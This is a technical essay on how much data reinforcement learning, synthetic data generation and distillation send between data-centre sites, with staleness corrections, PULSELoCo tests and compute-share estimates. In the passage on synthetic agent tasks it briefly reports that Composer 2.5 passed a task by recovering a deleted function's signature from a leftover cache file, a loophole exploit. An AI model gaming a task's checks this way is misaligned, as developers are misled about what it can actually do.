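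The simplest remedy is to limit the ratio, as ScaleRL does by capping each importance weight at a maximum value. GRPO instead uses clipping, which ignores the gradient from many tokens once their ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping makes training safer but discards more of the data as it ages. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) found that with 1,024 updates on the same batch of rollouts, normal clipping left the model stuck at a lower accuracy. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast learning at first, but training later collapsed.

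Zheng, Zhao and Chen saw the same pattern with data 256 updates old. Without clipping, training on this data sometimes kept pace with training on fresh data before it failed. Old rollouts evidently still contain useful information, but using it safely is difficult.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to rollouts that scored badly. The learner repeatedly lowers the probability of such a rollout until the current model would almost never write one of its tokens. The learner then keeps adjusting the model's behaviour on the tokens that follow, although the model would almost never reach them. Tian and colleagues fix this by dropping the whole rollout if it scored badly and any token's ratio falls below a tiny threshold.

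With this rule and the wider range, training ran for 4,096 updates on four batches of rollouts, so the fleet needed new weights four times instead of 1,024. Accuracy matched or beat that of standard GRPO on four of five models, and training took about a third less time on average. If the reference run could use the same schedule, with one update per step, it would send a full checkpoint about once a week, which averages 26 megabits per second.

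There are good reasons not to rely on that number. Tian and colleagues ran their tests on mathematics, and the two models they examined most closely had 7 billion parameters each. Their system also alternated between generation and learning. A developer with the fleet at another site would want to run both at once, with the learner training on one batch while the fleet wrote the next. The rollouts would then be up to twice as old as any in those tests.

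Other corrections have produced similar results over shorter lags. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng (2025) limits the average squared size of the importance weights and reports stable training on data at least 256 updates old, with results matching those from fresh data for models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compare each rollout's probability with an average for its group of attempts, which keeps one unlikely rollout from producing a very large weight. Under delays of up to 64 steps, their 8-billion-parameter model reached an average of 62.6 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.0 without delay, and finished at 60.8. GSPO, a rival method, reached 58.4 under the same delays and then fell to 46.4, below the model's score of 54.1 before training.

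Correcting for stale rollouts doesn't fully prevent the harm they cause. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16, and accuracy dropped for every algorithm it tested, with or without its own correction, although the correction helped at every level. *GAC* (2026) found asynchronous training much more prone to collapse than synchronous training, and proposed controlling how closely successive gradients point in the same direction.

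Developers can also reduce the lag itself. Li and colleagues distinguish staleness that builds up while the fleet generates a rollout from staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the learner. If the fleet generates rollouts faster than the learner can train on them, the queue grows, and each learner step makes every waiting rollout one step older. Li and colleagues' method drops surplus rollouts when the queue gets too long. It matched the accuracy of synchronous RL with 47% less GPU time. For a developer with a slow link, a shorter queue can make up for some of the transfer delay without using any bandwidth.

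### Tasks that take hours

Agent tasks can last much longer than mathematics problems. Suppose a rollout on a large programming job takes three hours. At 10 minutes per learner step, the weights used for the rollout would be 18 steps old when it finished, however fast the link was. Sending a full checkpoint over a 10 Gbit/s link would add 2.7 steps, or 15%. If the developer updated the fleet only once an hour, a delta covering six steps would be at most about 40 GB, which averages 0.09 Gbit/s, while a full checkpoint would need 4.4 Gbit/s.

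This is a reasonable argument that RL will become less sensitive to link caps, but it has several weak points. One is that most published training runs aren't like this yet. A whole training step took only a few minutes in both RadixArk's coding run and the software-engineering tests by Gao and colleagues.

Long rollouts alone can also cause more staleness than training tolerates, even before the link adds any delay. If training tolerates only eight steps of lag, 18 is already too many. The developer would have to use longer steps with more rollouts in each, or stronger corrections for staleness. Longer steps would further reduce weight traffic, but they would also produce fewer updates from the same amount of computing.

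The fleet doesn't have to keep the same weights for a whole rollout. In ScaleRL, it switches to new weights as soon as they arrive and continues its unfinished rollouts with them. Khatri and colleagues credit this with faster learning, because the data stays closer to what the current model would write. At the end of a three-hour rollout with continual updates, the weights that wrote the first token would be 18 steps old and those that wrote the last would be current, for an average age of nine steps. A transfer delay of 2.7 steps would raise that average by 30%, compared with 15% for a rollout with fixed weights. Developers who want the faster learning therefore have a reason to send updates often, even when their tasks are long.

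A real run would probably mix long and short tasks, and the short ones would still benefit from fresh weights. If the developer responded to a slow link by discarding the stalest rollouts, most of the discarded rollouts would be long. Li and colleagues warn that this skews training towards shorter and easier problems. Their method is more lenient with a long rollout if the current model would still write its text with a probability similar to that of the model that generated it.

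Nearly all the experiments on staleness used mathematics problems, so there is little direct evidence about long tasks. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) does test long tasks, but it uses evolution strategies, which try out many randomly altered copies of a model and move the weights towards the ones that score well, without computing a gradient from each token. When half the copies were up to 128 updates old, the final score was 66.4%, against 72.7% for the synchronous version. In a harsher test on a simulated shopping site, every copy after the first batch was stale, with a lag that grew to 128 updates, and the score after 200 updates was only 3.9 points lower. Evolution strategies don't use importance weights, so these results are little evidence of whether ordinary RL would tolerate the same lag.

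## Can the learner be split across sites?

So far, the whole learner has been at site A, where its chips average their gradients over fast internal links. Suppose a developer needs a learner too big for one site and puts half of it at another. The two halves then have to exchange gradients at every step, as in data-parallel pretraining. In the 32-bit format that RL learners commonly use, the reference model's gradient takes up 4 TB, and with one step every 10 minutes the link carries:

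4 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 600 seconds = 53 Gbit/s each way

That is a thirtieth of what data-parallel pretraining needs, because RL takes far fewer steps. But the learner sums its gradient over a large batch and finishes only at the end of the step, so the chips at both sites would wait for the exchange. Keeping them busy 90% of the time would take 480 Gbit/s. Plain-text rollouts and deltas need less than 1 Gbit/s each, so a developer under a link cap would try hard to keep the learner at one site.

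### How much of the computing the learner does

The inference-to-training compute ratio is the computing spent on rollouts divided by the computing spent on the learner. *AREAL-DTA*, a 2026 paper on faster RL training, shows where it comes from. If N GPUs are divided between the two jobs, the system runs at the speed of the slower one:

throughput = min(T_train × N_train ÷ N, T_roll × N_roll ÷ N)

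T_train and T_roll are the speeds the system would reach if all N GPUs did only training or only rollouts, respectively. The best split makes the two terms equal, so N_roll ÷ N_train = T_train ÷ T_roll. If the system can train on rollouts four times as fast as it can write them, the rollout fleet should get four times as many GPUs as the learner.

The largest run with a published ratio is by the AI company Reflection, which trained a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for coding and agentic work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio that varied between 3.9 and 5.4 over about four weeks. The system grew to 1,920 GPUs for the learner and 8,576 for the fleet.

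Smaller runs mostly have lower ratios of rollout hardware to training hardware. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, got the best throughput for a 106-billion-parameter model with 44 machines generating rollouts and 16 training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports 16 GPUs for rollouts and 8 for the learner. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an even split of 512 GPUs for a 397-billion-parameter model that operates computers, and *Thomson* (2026) describes a system with fewer GPUs for rollouts than for training.

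These are GPU counts, which measure computing accurately only if both groups are equally busy. The INTELLECT-2 ratio of 4.5 is based on arithmetic operations instead, and Jaghouar and colleagues expected it to rise as models took on harder tasks. The Beam run, well over a year later and with a far larger model, had about the same ratio, so the published figures don't yet show that increase.

In synchronous RL, where the same chips alternate between generation and training, the share of time spent on each gives another estimate. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation takes up to 83.1% of the time on reasoning tasks, or about 4.9 times as long as everything else. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 58% when its reasoning was longer.

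The share of time spent on rollouts can overstate how much computing they need, because it includes the wait for the slowest rollouts. Sheng and colleagues found that the longest 1% of rollouts could be ten times the median length.

### What raises and lowers the ratio

Longer reasoning raises the share of RL time spent on generation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of RL on the same 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts design. In the first stage, which used short rollouts, generation took 0.94 hours and training took 1.64 hours. In the second, which used longer rollouts, generation took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical step. Some of that time was spent waiting for the longest rollouts, since the average was about 3,700 tokens but a few ran to the limit of 16,384.

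Harder tasks raise the ratio if the developer discards groups of rollouts that all got the same reward. With 16 attempts per problem and a 10% chance of success on each, every attempt fails in 19% of groups, so the fleet has to generate 1.2 times as many rollouts as the learner uses. With a 1% chance, every attempt fails in 85% of groups, and the fleet has to generate 6.7 times as many. Developers have reason to avoid such hard tasks, though. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on a set of mathematics problems until they removed both the easiest and the hardest ones.

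In agentic tasks, more frequent weight updates use more bandwidth and also add computing work for the fleet, though not for the learner. In Reflection's system, a rollout switched to new weights as soon as they arrived, and the fleet had to reprocess the whole conversation with them at the next turn.

Judge models also need inference GPUs. *RLPE* (2026), a small experiment in teaching a model to write prompts, used two GPUs for the learner, one for rollouts and two for grading. Counting the graders triples its ratio of inference to learner GPUs, from 0.5 to 1.5. Reflection ran its judges as a separate service, and the 10,500 GPUs it reports cover only its learner and fleet, so its full ratio was probably somewhat higher than the published one.

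Reusing rollouts lowers the ratio, because the learner does more work on each one. If the learner in a run with a ratio of 4 trained on every rollout four times, inference and training would need equal computing. Faster inference also lowers the ratio. Reflection later built a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which made text generation 1.9 to 3 times as fast. Doubling the speed would halve the number of inference chips needed, although the draft model would have to stay accurate as RL changed the main one.

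Faster training shifts the best split of GPUs toward rollouts. *AREAL-DTA* reports a way to avoid repeating the learner's work on text that several rollouts share. With it, the best split of eight GPUs moved from two for rollouts and six for training to five for rollouts and three for training.

### How far a learner at one site can stretch

If an RL run needs r rollout chips for every learner chip, a learner that fills one site can use the rollouts from r more sites of the same size. The run can therefore grow to 1 + r sites before the learner itself has to be split. At a ratio of 4, that is five sites.

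| Run | Ratio | RL compute that a one-site learner supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 3.9 to 5.4 | 4.9 to 6.4 sites |
| INTELLECT-2, from Jaghouar and colleagues | 4.5 (operations) | 5.5 sites |
| INTELLECT-3, from Senghaas and colleagues | 2.75 | 3.75 sites |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 2 | 3 sites |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 1 | 2 sites |

The figures in the last column are calculated, and none of these runs came near the limit. Reflection's learner filled only 30 racks, with 64 GPUs used in each, which made it less than a third of the size of the 6,144-GPU cluster that pretrained the same model. Sheng and colleagues mention an xAI run at a scale of 200,000 GPUs. At a ratio of 4, its learner would have about 40,000.

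The limit could matter in a cluster of many modest sites. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario spreads 3.7 million GPUs over 23 sites, an average of about 160,000 per site. If the whole cluster did RL at a ratio of 4, the learner would need 740,000 GPUs, or between four and five average sites. The largest site, at 800 megawatts, could hold the learner only if the ratio were above 11.

A developer trying to hide a large run in small facilities would face the same problem. The fleet is easy to divide, since a copy of the reference model needs only about 25 chips, but the learner is not. The developer could train for longer with a smaller learner, or choose methods that use more inference. Jaghouar and colleagues point to VinePPO, which generates extra rollouts to estimate how likely a partly finished attempt is to succeed. Such choices would let the run use more computing with a single learner,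 but the model might learn less from the extra rollouts than it would with a larger learner.

### PULSELoCo

Miahi and Belilovsky designed PULSELoCo for learners that do have to spread out. It combines DiLoCo with the rounding effect that keeps deltas small, since even after several steps most weights have moved too little to change their BF16 values. One round works like this:

1. As in ordinary DiLoCo, every group of learner chips takes H steps from the same weights, θ, on its own rollouts, and subtracts its final weights from θ to get Δ.
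2. The group adds e, the changes it held back in earlier rounds, to get s = Δ + e.
3. It applies a visibility test to each weight. The change passes if θ − s and θ round to different BF16 values.
4. It sends the changes that pass, at full 32-bit precision, with their positions. It clears those entries from e and saves the rest there for the next round.
5. The groups average the changes, counting a missing entry as zero, and finish the round with DiLoCo's usual outer step.

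The weight of 0.01 in the earlier example starts exactly on a BF16 value and rounds to a different one once it has moved by about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Eight steps of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ move it by up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the group stores the change instead of sending it. If the weight moves the full 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in this round and again in the same direction in the next, the total is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. That changes the rounded value, so the group sends the whole total.

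Storing small changes keeps them from being lost, but they arrive late, so PULSELoCo produces slightly different weights from DiLoCo. The deltas sent to the fleet, however, are exact.

### Tests of PULSELoCo

Miahi and Belilovsky trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using four groups of learner chips. They compared PULSELoCo with plain DiLoCo and with data parallelism, repeating each run three times. The groups merged every eight steps for the three Qwen models and every four for the Llama model.

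With PULSELoCo, each group sent 3.6% to 5.2% of its values per merge, which reduced the data for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. With 50 seconds of computing between merges, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time would take about 2.6 Gbit/s instead of 44 Gbit/s. Data parallelism would send about 244 GB over the eight steps between merges, 138 times as much as PULSELoCo.

PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at the start, while changes were still building up in storage. By the end, its accuracy was within the variation between repeated runs of DiLoCo, whose accuracy stayed close to that of data parallelism for most of the models. Three repeats are enough to rule out a large loss of accuracy but could miss a small one.

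The bandwidth figures are calculations, and Templar Research's *Introducing PULSELoCo* describes the sizes as "not end-to-end networking measurements". Miahi and Belilovsky's RL run over the public internet used only deltas, and its learner chips had fast connections to one another.

The table below applies these settings to the reference run, with the learner split between two sites. It assumes that the 17-fold compression carries over to a model more than a hundred times larger, which nobody has shown.

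| Method | Sent each way per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate | Link that keeps chips busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 32-bit | 4 TB | 10 minutes | 53 Gbit/s | 480 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, merge every 8 steps | 4 TB | 80 minutes | 6.7 Gbit/s | 60 Gbit/s |
| PULSELoCo, merge every 8 steps | 230 GB | 80 minutes | 0.4 Gbit/s | 3.5 Gbit/s |

The 10-minute step is in line with recent large runs. Steps took about 7 minutes in *Qwen-CUA* and 25 in INTELLECT-3. With one-minute steps, every rate in the table would be ten times higher.

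The developer can't save much more bandwidth by merging less often, because Miahi and Belilovsky already chose the longest intervals that stayed stable. In these tests, the fleet ran the shared weights, which changed only at a merge, so by the last of eight steps between merges a group was training on rollouts from weights seven steps old. Pretraining has no rollouts to go stale, and groups can merge every 24 to 100 steps.

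They leave larger models, tasks with many turns and lower-precision formats to future work. All four models were also dense, while most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. The tests used Adam, so it is unclear whether the results would hold with Muon, which Senghaas and colleagues used to train INTELLECT-3. The same question is open for deltas. A developer who needed to split a trillion-parameter learner today would be relying on a method tested only at 7 billion parameters and on one kind of task.

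There is even less evidence for other low-communication methods in RL. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lets groups continue without waiting for one another, which would suit learners that run at different speeds, but the tests cover only pretraining. Jaghouar and colleagues proposed training separate models on different kinds of reasoning and merging their weights, either during training or at the end, but left this for future work.

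### Separate learners for separate skills

A developer can also avoid exchanging gradients between sites by giving each site its own model to train. Reflection trained one expert version of Beam on reasoning and agentic tasks and another on helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then used on-policy distillation to combine them, as DeepSeek did with its V4 models. The experts' learners could run at different sites, although Reflection doesn't say that they did.

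The combined model came close to the experts overall. It beat the agentic expert on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test (67.1 to 62.2), but trailed it on DeepSWE, another coding test (40.2 to 43.4). On a long-context test it scored 78.7, slightly above the alignment expert's 78.0.

This approach adds a distillation stage, which needs its own learner, and it helps only if the work divides into skills of similar size. Reflection's work didn't divide evenly, since the company lists the full deployment of about 10,500 GPUs under agentic RL. If agentic training alone outgrew one site, a developer would have to divide it further, for example into coding and web search, and the experts might then miss skills that carry over between kinds of task.

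## What does synthetic data production send between sites?

Synthetic data production usually needs to send the model weights to each site only once. The sites send back text, but no learner is waiting for it. The training run that will use the text may be weeks away, so a slow link matters only if the text is still in transit when training starts.

### A trillion tokens over a slow link

Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens from a site with a 100 Mbit/s connection:

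1 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 4 TB

4 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 Mbit/s = 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days

Copying the reference run's 2 TB checkpoint to the site first would take another 1.9 days. Data-parallel pretraining of the same model sends 2 TB of gradients each way at every step, so a trillion tokens of text add up to the same traffic as two steps, or 20 seconds of training.

The site doesn't need to send the log-probabilities that RL uses, so each token takes 4 bytes instead of 8. The reference fleet would write a trillion tokens in 2.3 days, somewhat faster than this link could carry them. Keeping up would take 160 Mbit/s, or 85 Mbit/s if the developer packed each token into 17 bits. The site can also store the text on disk and send it later. A trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes, which fit on one hard drive that the developer could send by courier.

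If the model in training has a different vocabulary from the one that wrote the data, the site has to send plain text instead of token IDs, but this hardly changes the total. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) measured 4.84 bytes per token for English web text and 3.67 for reasoning text.

### Rewriting existing documents

The largest published volumes of synthetic data come from rewriting, in which a model turns a web page into, say, a set of questions and answers or a clearer explanation, so that pretraining covers the same facts in several forms. The company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 20-trillion-token data mix of Trinity Large, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion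 were code. The web rewriting built on the method in *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose experiments mostly trained small models on equal parts original and rewritten text.

DatologyAI's software ran on clusters with different types of GPU, which is possible because the copies of the generating model don't have to stay synchronized. Eight trillion tokens take up 32 TB, which could be sent in about seven hours over a 10 Gbit/s link or about 30 days over a 100 Mbit/s link.

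If the model had been pretrained across two sites with data parallelism, each site would have sent about 3,500 times as much data in gradients as there is in the synthetic text. Sirovatka and colleagues used a single cluster, and the batch sizes they report imply about 139,000 training steps. At 0.8 TB per step, each site would have sent 111,000 TB in total. Merging the sites' updates every 30 steps with Covenant-72B's compression would have cut that to about 50 TB, not much more than the text.

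The site that rewrites documents also has to receive the originals, which can be larger than the rewrites. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average web document had 1,243 tokens and its encyclopedia-style rewrite had 708. With one rewrite per document, incoming traffic would be 1.8 times outgoing traffic. Making several rewrites of each document would lower that ratio, and a site could download public web pages directly instead of receiving them from another site.

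Some methods update the generating model during pretraining, so its weights have to be sent more than once. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes retraining the generator with RL whenever pretraining stops improving, so that it rewrites the material the model hasn't yet learned. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, this made limited data go 3.4 to 5.2 times as far as repeating it. If a developer did the same at the reference run's scale and replaced the generator ten times, sending the full checkpoints would add 20 TB of traffic. Each checkpoint would take 27 minutes to send over a 10 Gbit/s link, which is short compared with a pretraining run of several weeks.

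### Problems, solutions and agent sessions

For mathematics, code and science, developers often have a model write worked solutions to a set of problems. NVIDIA describes doing this for one of its models, using openly licensed models such as GPT-OSS-120B and then checking the results with compilers and numerical tests. It also had models write questions and answers about passages from long documents.

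Prime Intellect produced two datasets of this kind on machines that volunteers and companies around the world contributed. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), the first contains 2 million responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The tasks included competition mathematics, programming, science questions and changes to real software. Programs checked some of the answers and judge models scored the rest.

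Prime Intellect limited each response to 12,000 tokens, so the dataset has at most 24 billion tokens, or 96 GB. One 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 takes about 670 GB. Each contributed machine that held the full model therefore had to download at least seven times as much data as all the machines together sent back. Splitting a fleet into many small sites multiplies this download but does not change the amount of text.

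The second dataset, SYNTHETIC-2, has 4 million responses. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs, from consumer graphics cards to data-centre machines, joined within three days. Some of the responses are worked solutions for training smaller models. Others come from three weaker models, whose success rates show how hard each task is, which helps developers choose tasks for RL. If the responses were no longer than those in SYNTHETIC-1 and the GPUs generated them all in three days, total traffic averaged at most 6 Mbit/s, a tenth of a typical home upload speed.

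The sizes below count 4 bytes per token, and the last column converts them into steps of the reference run's data-parallel pretraining.

| Dataset | Tokens | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Equivalent pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTHETIC-1 | at most 24 billion | 96 GB | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| SYNTHETIC-2, same length limit assumed | at most 48 billion | 192 GB | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 4 TB | 3.7 days | 2 |
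| Trinity Large's synthetic text | about 8 trillion | 32 TB | 30 days | 16 |

As with RL rollouts, a site can send less data by checking the answers first and dropping those that fail. Prime Intellect kept only 900,000 of SYNTHETIC-1's responses for ordinary training, so a developer who didn't want the failed responses could have sent less than half the data.

Developers also synthesise tasks for agents. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one method, an agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest working. The new task is to rebuild the feature, and the tests check whether the attempt succeeded. Cursor creates harder tasks during the RL run as the model masters the old ones, so this data has a deadline, though a loose one. A task is little more than a list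 of deletions and a set of tests, and the codebase can stay on the machines that use it. Making tasks without loopholes seems harder than moving them between sites. For example, Composer 2.5 solved one task by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

Recorded agent sessions are longer. Cursor says that a single rollout can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. A session of 300,000 tokens is 1.2 MB as token IDs, so a million sessions would total 1.2 TB and cross a 100 Mbit/s link in 27 hours. With one 0.5 MB screenshot for every 500 tokens, the same sessions would total 300 TB and take nine months to send at 100 Mbit/s, or less than three days at 10 Gbit/s.

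### Splitting the generating model between machines

All these figures assume that each site holds at least one whole copy of the model. Many of the machines that contributed to SYNTHETIC-2 were too small for that, so the system divided the model into consecutive stages (Prime Intellect, *SYNTHETIC-2*, 2025). Each machine ran its own layers and sent the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next stage. The last machine produced a token and sent it back to the first, which started on the next token.

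Activations are much larger than text. The reference model's activations are 7,168 numbers per token, which take about 14 KB in a 16-bit format, 3,600 times the size of a token ID. A copy of the model split across two eight-GPU machines would send 0.9 Gbit/s from one machine to the other at the reference run's 500 tokens a second per chip. If every copy in the reference fleet were split between the two sites, the link would need 573 Gbit/s instead of 0.16.

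Delay also matters more, because each new token has to wait for a full trip around the group. If that trip took 100 milliseconds, each response could grow by at most 10 tokens a second, although the machines could work on many responses at once. Prime Intellect grouped machines that were close to one another to reduce this delay. A developer with data centres doesn't need to split a copy of the model between sites, since 25 chips can hold the reference model. The problem affects people who are pooling consumer hardware or trying to hide a large model on very small machines.

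### Distillation with text or with probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them, so the traffic is the same as for any other synthetic text.

The teacher can also provide the probability it assigns to every entry in its vocabulary at each position in a text. This full list gives the student much more information than the one token the teacher chose, but for a vocabulary of 131,072 entries it takes 262 KB per token in a 16-bit format. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* that the full lists for one 1,000-token response contain about 150 million log-probabilities. Developers therefore usually keep only the few most likely tokens, known as the top-k.

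Each option would need the following bandwidth if the teacher's site sent data for 5 million tokens a second, the rate at which the reference fleet writes.

| Sent for each token | Bytes | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 4 | 0.16 Gbit/s |
| Token ID and one log-probability | 8 | 0.32 Gbit/s |
| Top 5 choices with log-probabilities | 40 | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Full list, 16-bit | 262,144 | 10.5 Tbit/s |
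| Full list, 32-bit | 524,288 | 21 Tbit/s |

Sending the full lists would need more than six times the bandwidth of data-parallel pretraining. This is the one kind of synthetic data that a link cap could clearly stop, but developers have good substitutes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that training on text sampled from the teacher works towards the same goal as training on its full probabilities. A site could send 65,000 tokens of ordinary text in the space of one list of 16-bit values, so a developer short of bandwidth would do better to generate and send more text.

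The lists are also highly redundant, because the reference model would compute all 131,072 scores from the 7,168 numbers in its last layer. A learner with its own copy of the teacher's final matrix, which takes about 1.9 GB, could rebuild the full list from those numbers, which take 14 KB per token. Sending them instead of the list would reduce the traffic 18-fold without discarding anything, but the remaining 573 Gbit/s would still be far too much for a tightly capped link.

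### Where the teacher sits in on-policy distillation

A student that learns only from the teacher's text can struggle once it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, because it has seen no examples of how to continue from there. On-policy distillation reduces this problem by having the teacher compute its own probability for every token in the student's rollouts. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls these probabilities a dense reward signal, whereas a rollout in RL usually gets a single score.

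On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. Thinking Machines Lab cites a result from the Qwen developers, who reached 74.4 on a mathematics benchmark with 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation, while RL took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6. In a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student, Thinking Machines Lab needed about 150 steps.

In on-policy distillation, the fleet needs regular updates of the student's weights, as in RL, but the teacher's site needs only one copy of the teacher's weights because they never change. On a slow link, this method has one advantage over ordinary RL, because the teacher can grade unfinished rollouts and the learner doesn't have to wait hours for a long task to end.

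A developer can put the teacher at any of three places:

- **With the learner.** Like a judge model there, the teacher adds no traffic between sites, and even full probability lists would stay on the fast internal network. But the teacher takes up chips at the site where space is scarcest. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, counting a 32-billion-parameter teacher, grading took about as many operations as all the student's work.
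- **With the fleet.** The teacher grades each rollout before it leaves, which adds one log-probability per token. The reference run's rollouts would then need 0.48 Gbit/s instead of 0.32, or about 1.9 Gbit/s with five candidate tokens at each position.
- **At a third site.** The traffic to the teacher is the same 0.16 Gbit/s that a remote judge would need, but the teacher also returns a few bytes per token.

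Inefficient software can inflate these numbers. Patiño and colleagues ran a 235-billion-parameter teacher on a separate server and found that returning the log-probabilities became a bottleneck. Sending them in binary instead of text cut each message to about a fifth of its size.

LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a worse case, in a system where the student picks several candidate tokens at each position and the teacher scores them. The original software combined the candidates from all positions into one list and had the teacher score the whole list at every position. With five candidates per position, a response of 18,675 tokens, the average for the untrained student in LMSYS's experiment, needs about 93,000 scores. If no candidate repeated, the original software would have produced 1.7 billion. The new version returns only the scores needed.

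There is little direct evidence of how on-policy distillation performs when the teacher and learner are far apart. LMSYS ran the teacher, student and learner on one machine with eight GPUs, and Patiño and colleagues don't report how far their teacher was from the learner. If the teacher sends only a few probabilities per token, the traffic is so similar to RL's that distance should cause no new difficulty.

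Cursor did without a separate teacher. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake partway through a rollout, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The same model, given the hint, then served as the teacher for that turn. A learner could do this on its own chips, and the only extra data would be the text of the hint.

### Training text through public interfaces

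The teacher and the student can belong to different developers. AI companies sell access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept a prompt and return text over the ordinary internet without sending the model's weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that they used fraudulent accounts and collected the responses to train their own models, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

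Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. It attributes another 23 million to Moonshot AI in the same months.

Anthropic doesn't give the length of these exchanges. A rough indication comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", or something like a thousand tokens each. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, to allow for long coding sessions, the traffic would be small:

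- MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to about 520 GB, which a 100 Mbit/s connection could carry in 12 hours.
- Alibaba's 151 million would come to about 6 TB, or three steps of the reference run's pretraining traffic in one direction.
- On the busiest day, Alibaba's traffic would have averaged 11 Mbit/s.

These attributions come from one company, Anthropic, which competes with the developers it names. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The volume of traffic is also better established than its value. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these, but neither report includes the experiments. Still, several developers apparently went to considerable trouble and expense to get this text,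 which suggests they found it useful.

A rule written for training runs might not cover synthetic data production. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts synthetic data generation as research spending outside the final run. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, payment methods and repetitive prompts. A flow of 11 Mbit/s spread over thousands of accounts would be very hard to find by measuring traffic on a link.

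## How much of frontier training compute goes to these phases?

In early 2025, DeepSeek's RL took a few per cent as much compute as its pretraining. By 2026, Cursor was using more compute for the later stages of training than had been used to train the model it started from. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't appear to have published how compute was split between phases for their current models, so estimates for them rely on outside analysts, smaller developers and indirect measures. Even fewer figures are available for synthetic data.

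### Operations, chip-hours and money

Two developers with identical runs could report very different RL shares. One might count arithmetic operations and the other chip-hours or money. They might also measure RL against one finished model or against a whole year of research. Some figures compare RL with pretraining alone and others with the whole run. For example, RL that uses 50% as much compute as pretraining is only a third of the two combined.

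Operations and chip-hours differ because chips rarely run at full speed. Denain and Wu convert one into the other like this:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful arithmetic. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for RL (5% to 20% in the main text, 1% to 10% in the appendix), because RL consists largely of inference. In inference, a model writes each response one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active weights from memory again for every new token, so memory speed limits it more than arithmetic speed does. In training, the chip processes whole texts at once and uses the weights on thousands of tokens each time it reads them.

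The reference run falls within the appendix's range. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating 500 tokens a second from a model with 32 billion active parameters takes 3.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, or 3.2% of an H100's peak.

RL's share of training compute can be much larger in chip-hours than in operations. Suppose RL accounts for 20% of a run's operations, and pretraining runs at 23% utilisation, near the middle of its range. RL then takes 36% of the chip-hours if it runs at 10% utilisation, and 64% if it runs at 3.2%. Chip-hours are the more useful measure here, because they determine how many chips a developer has to house and connect.

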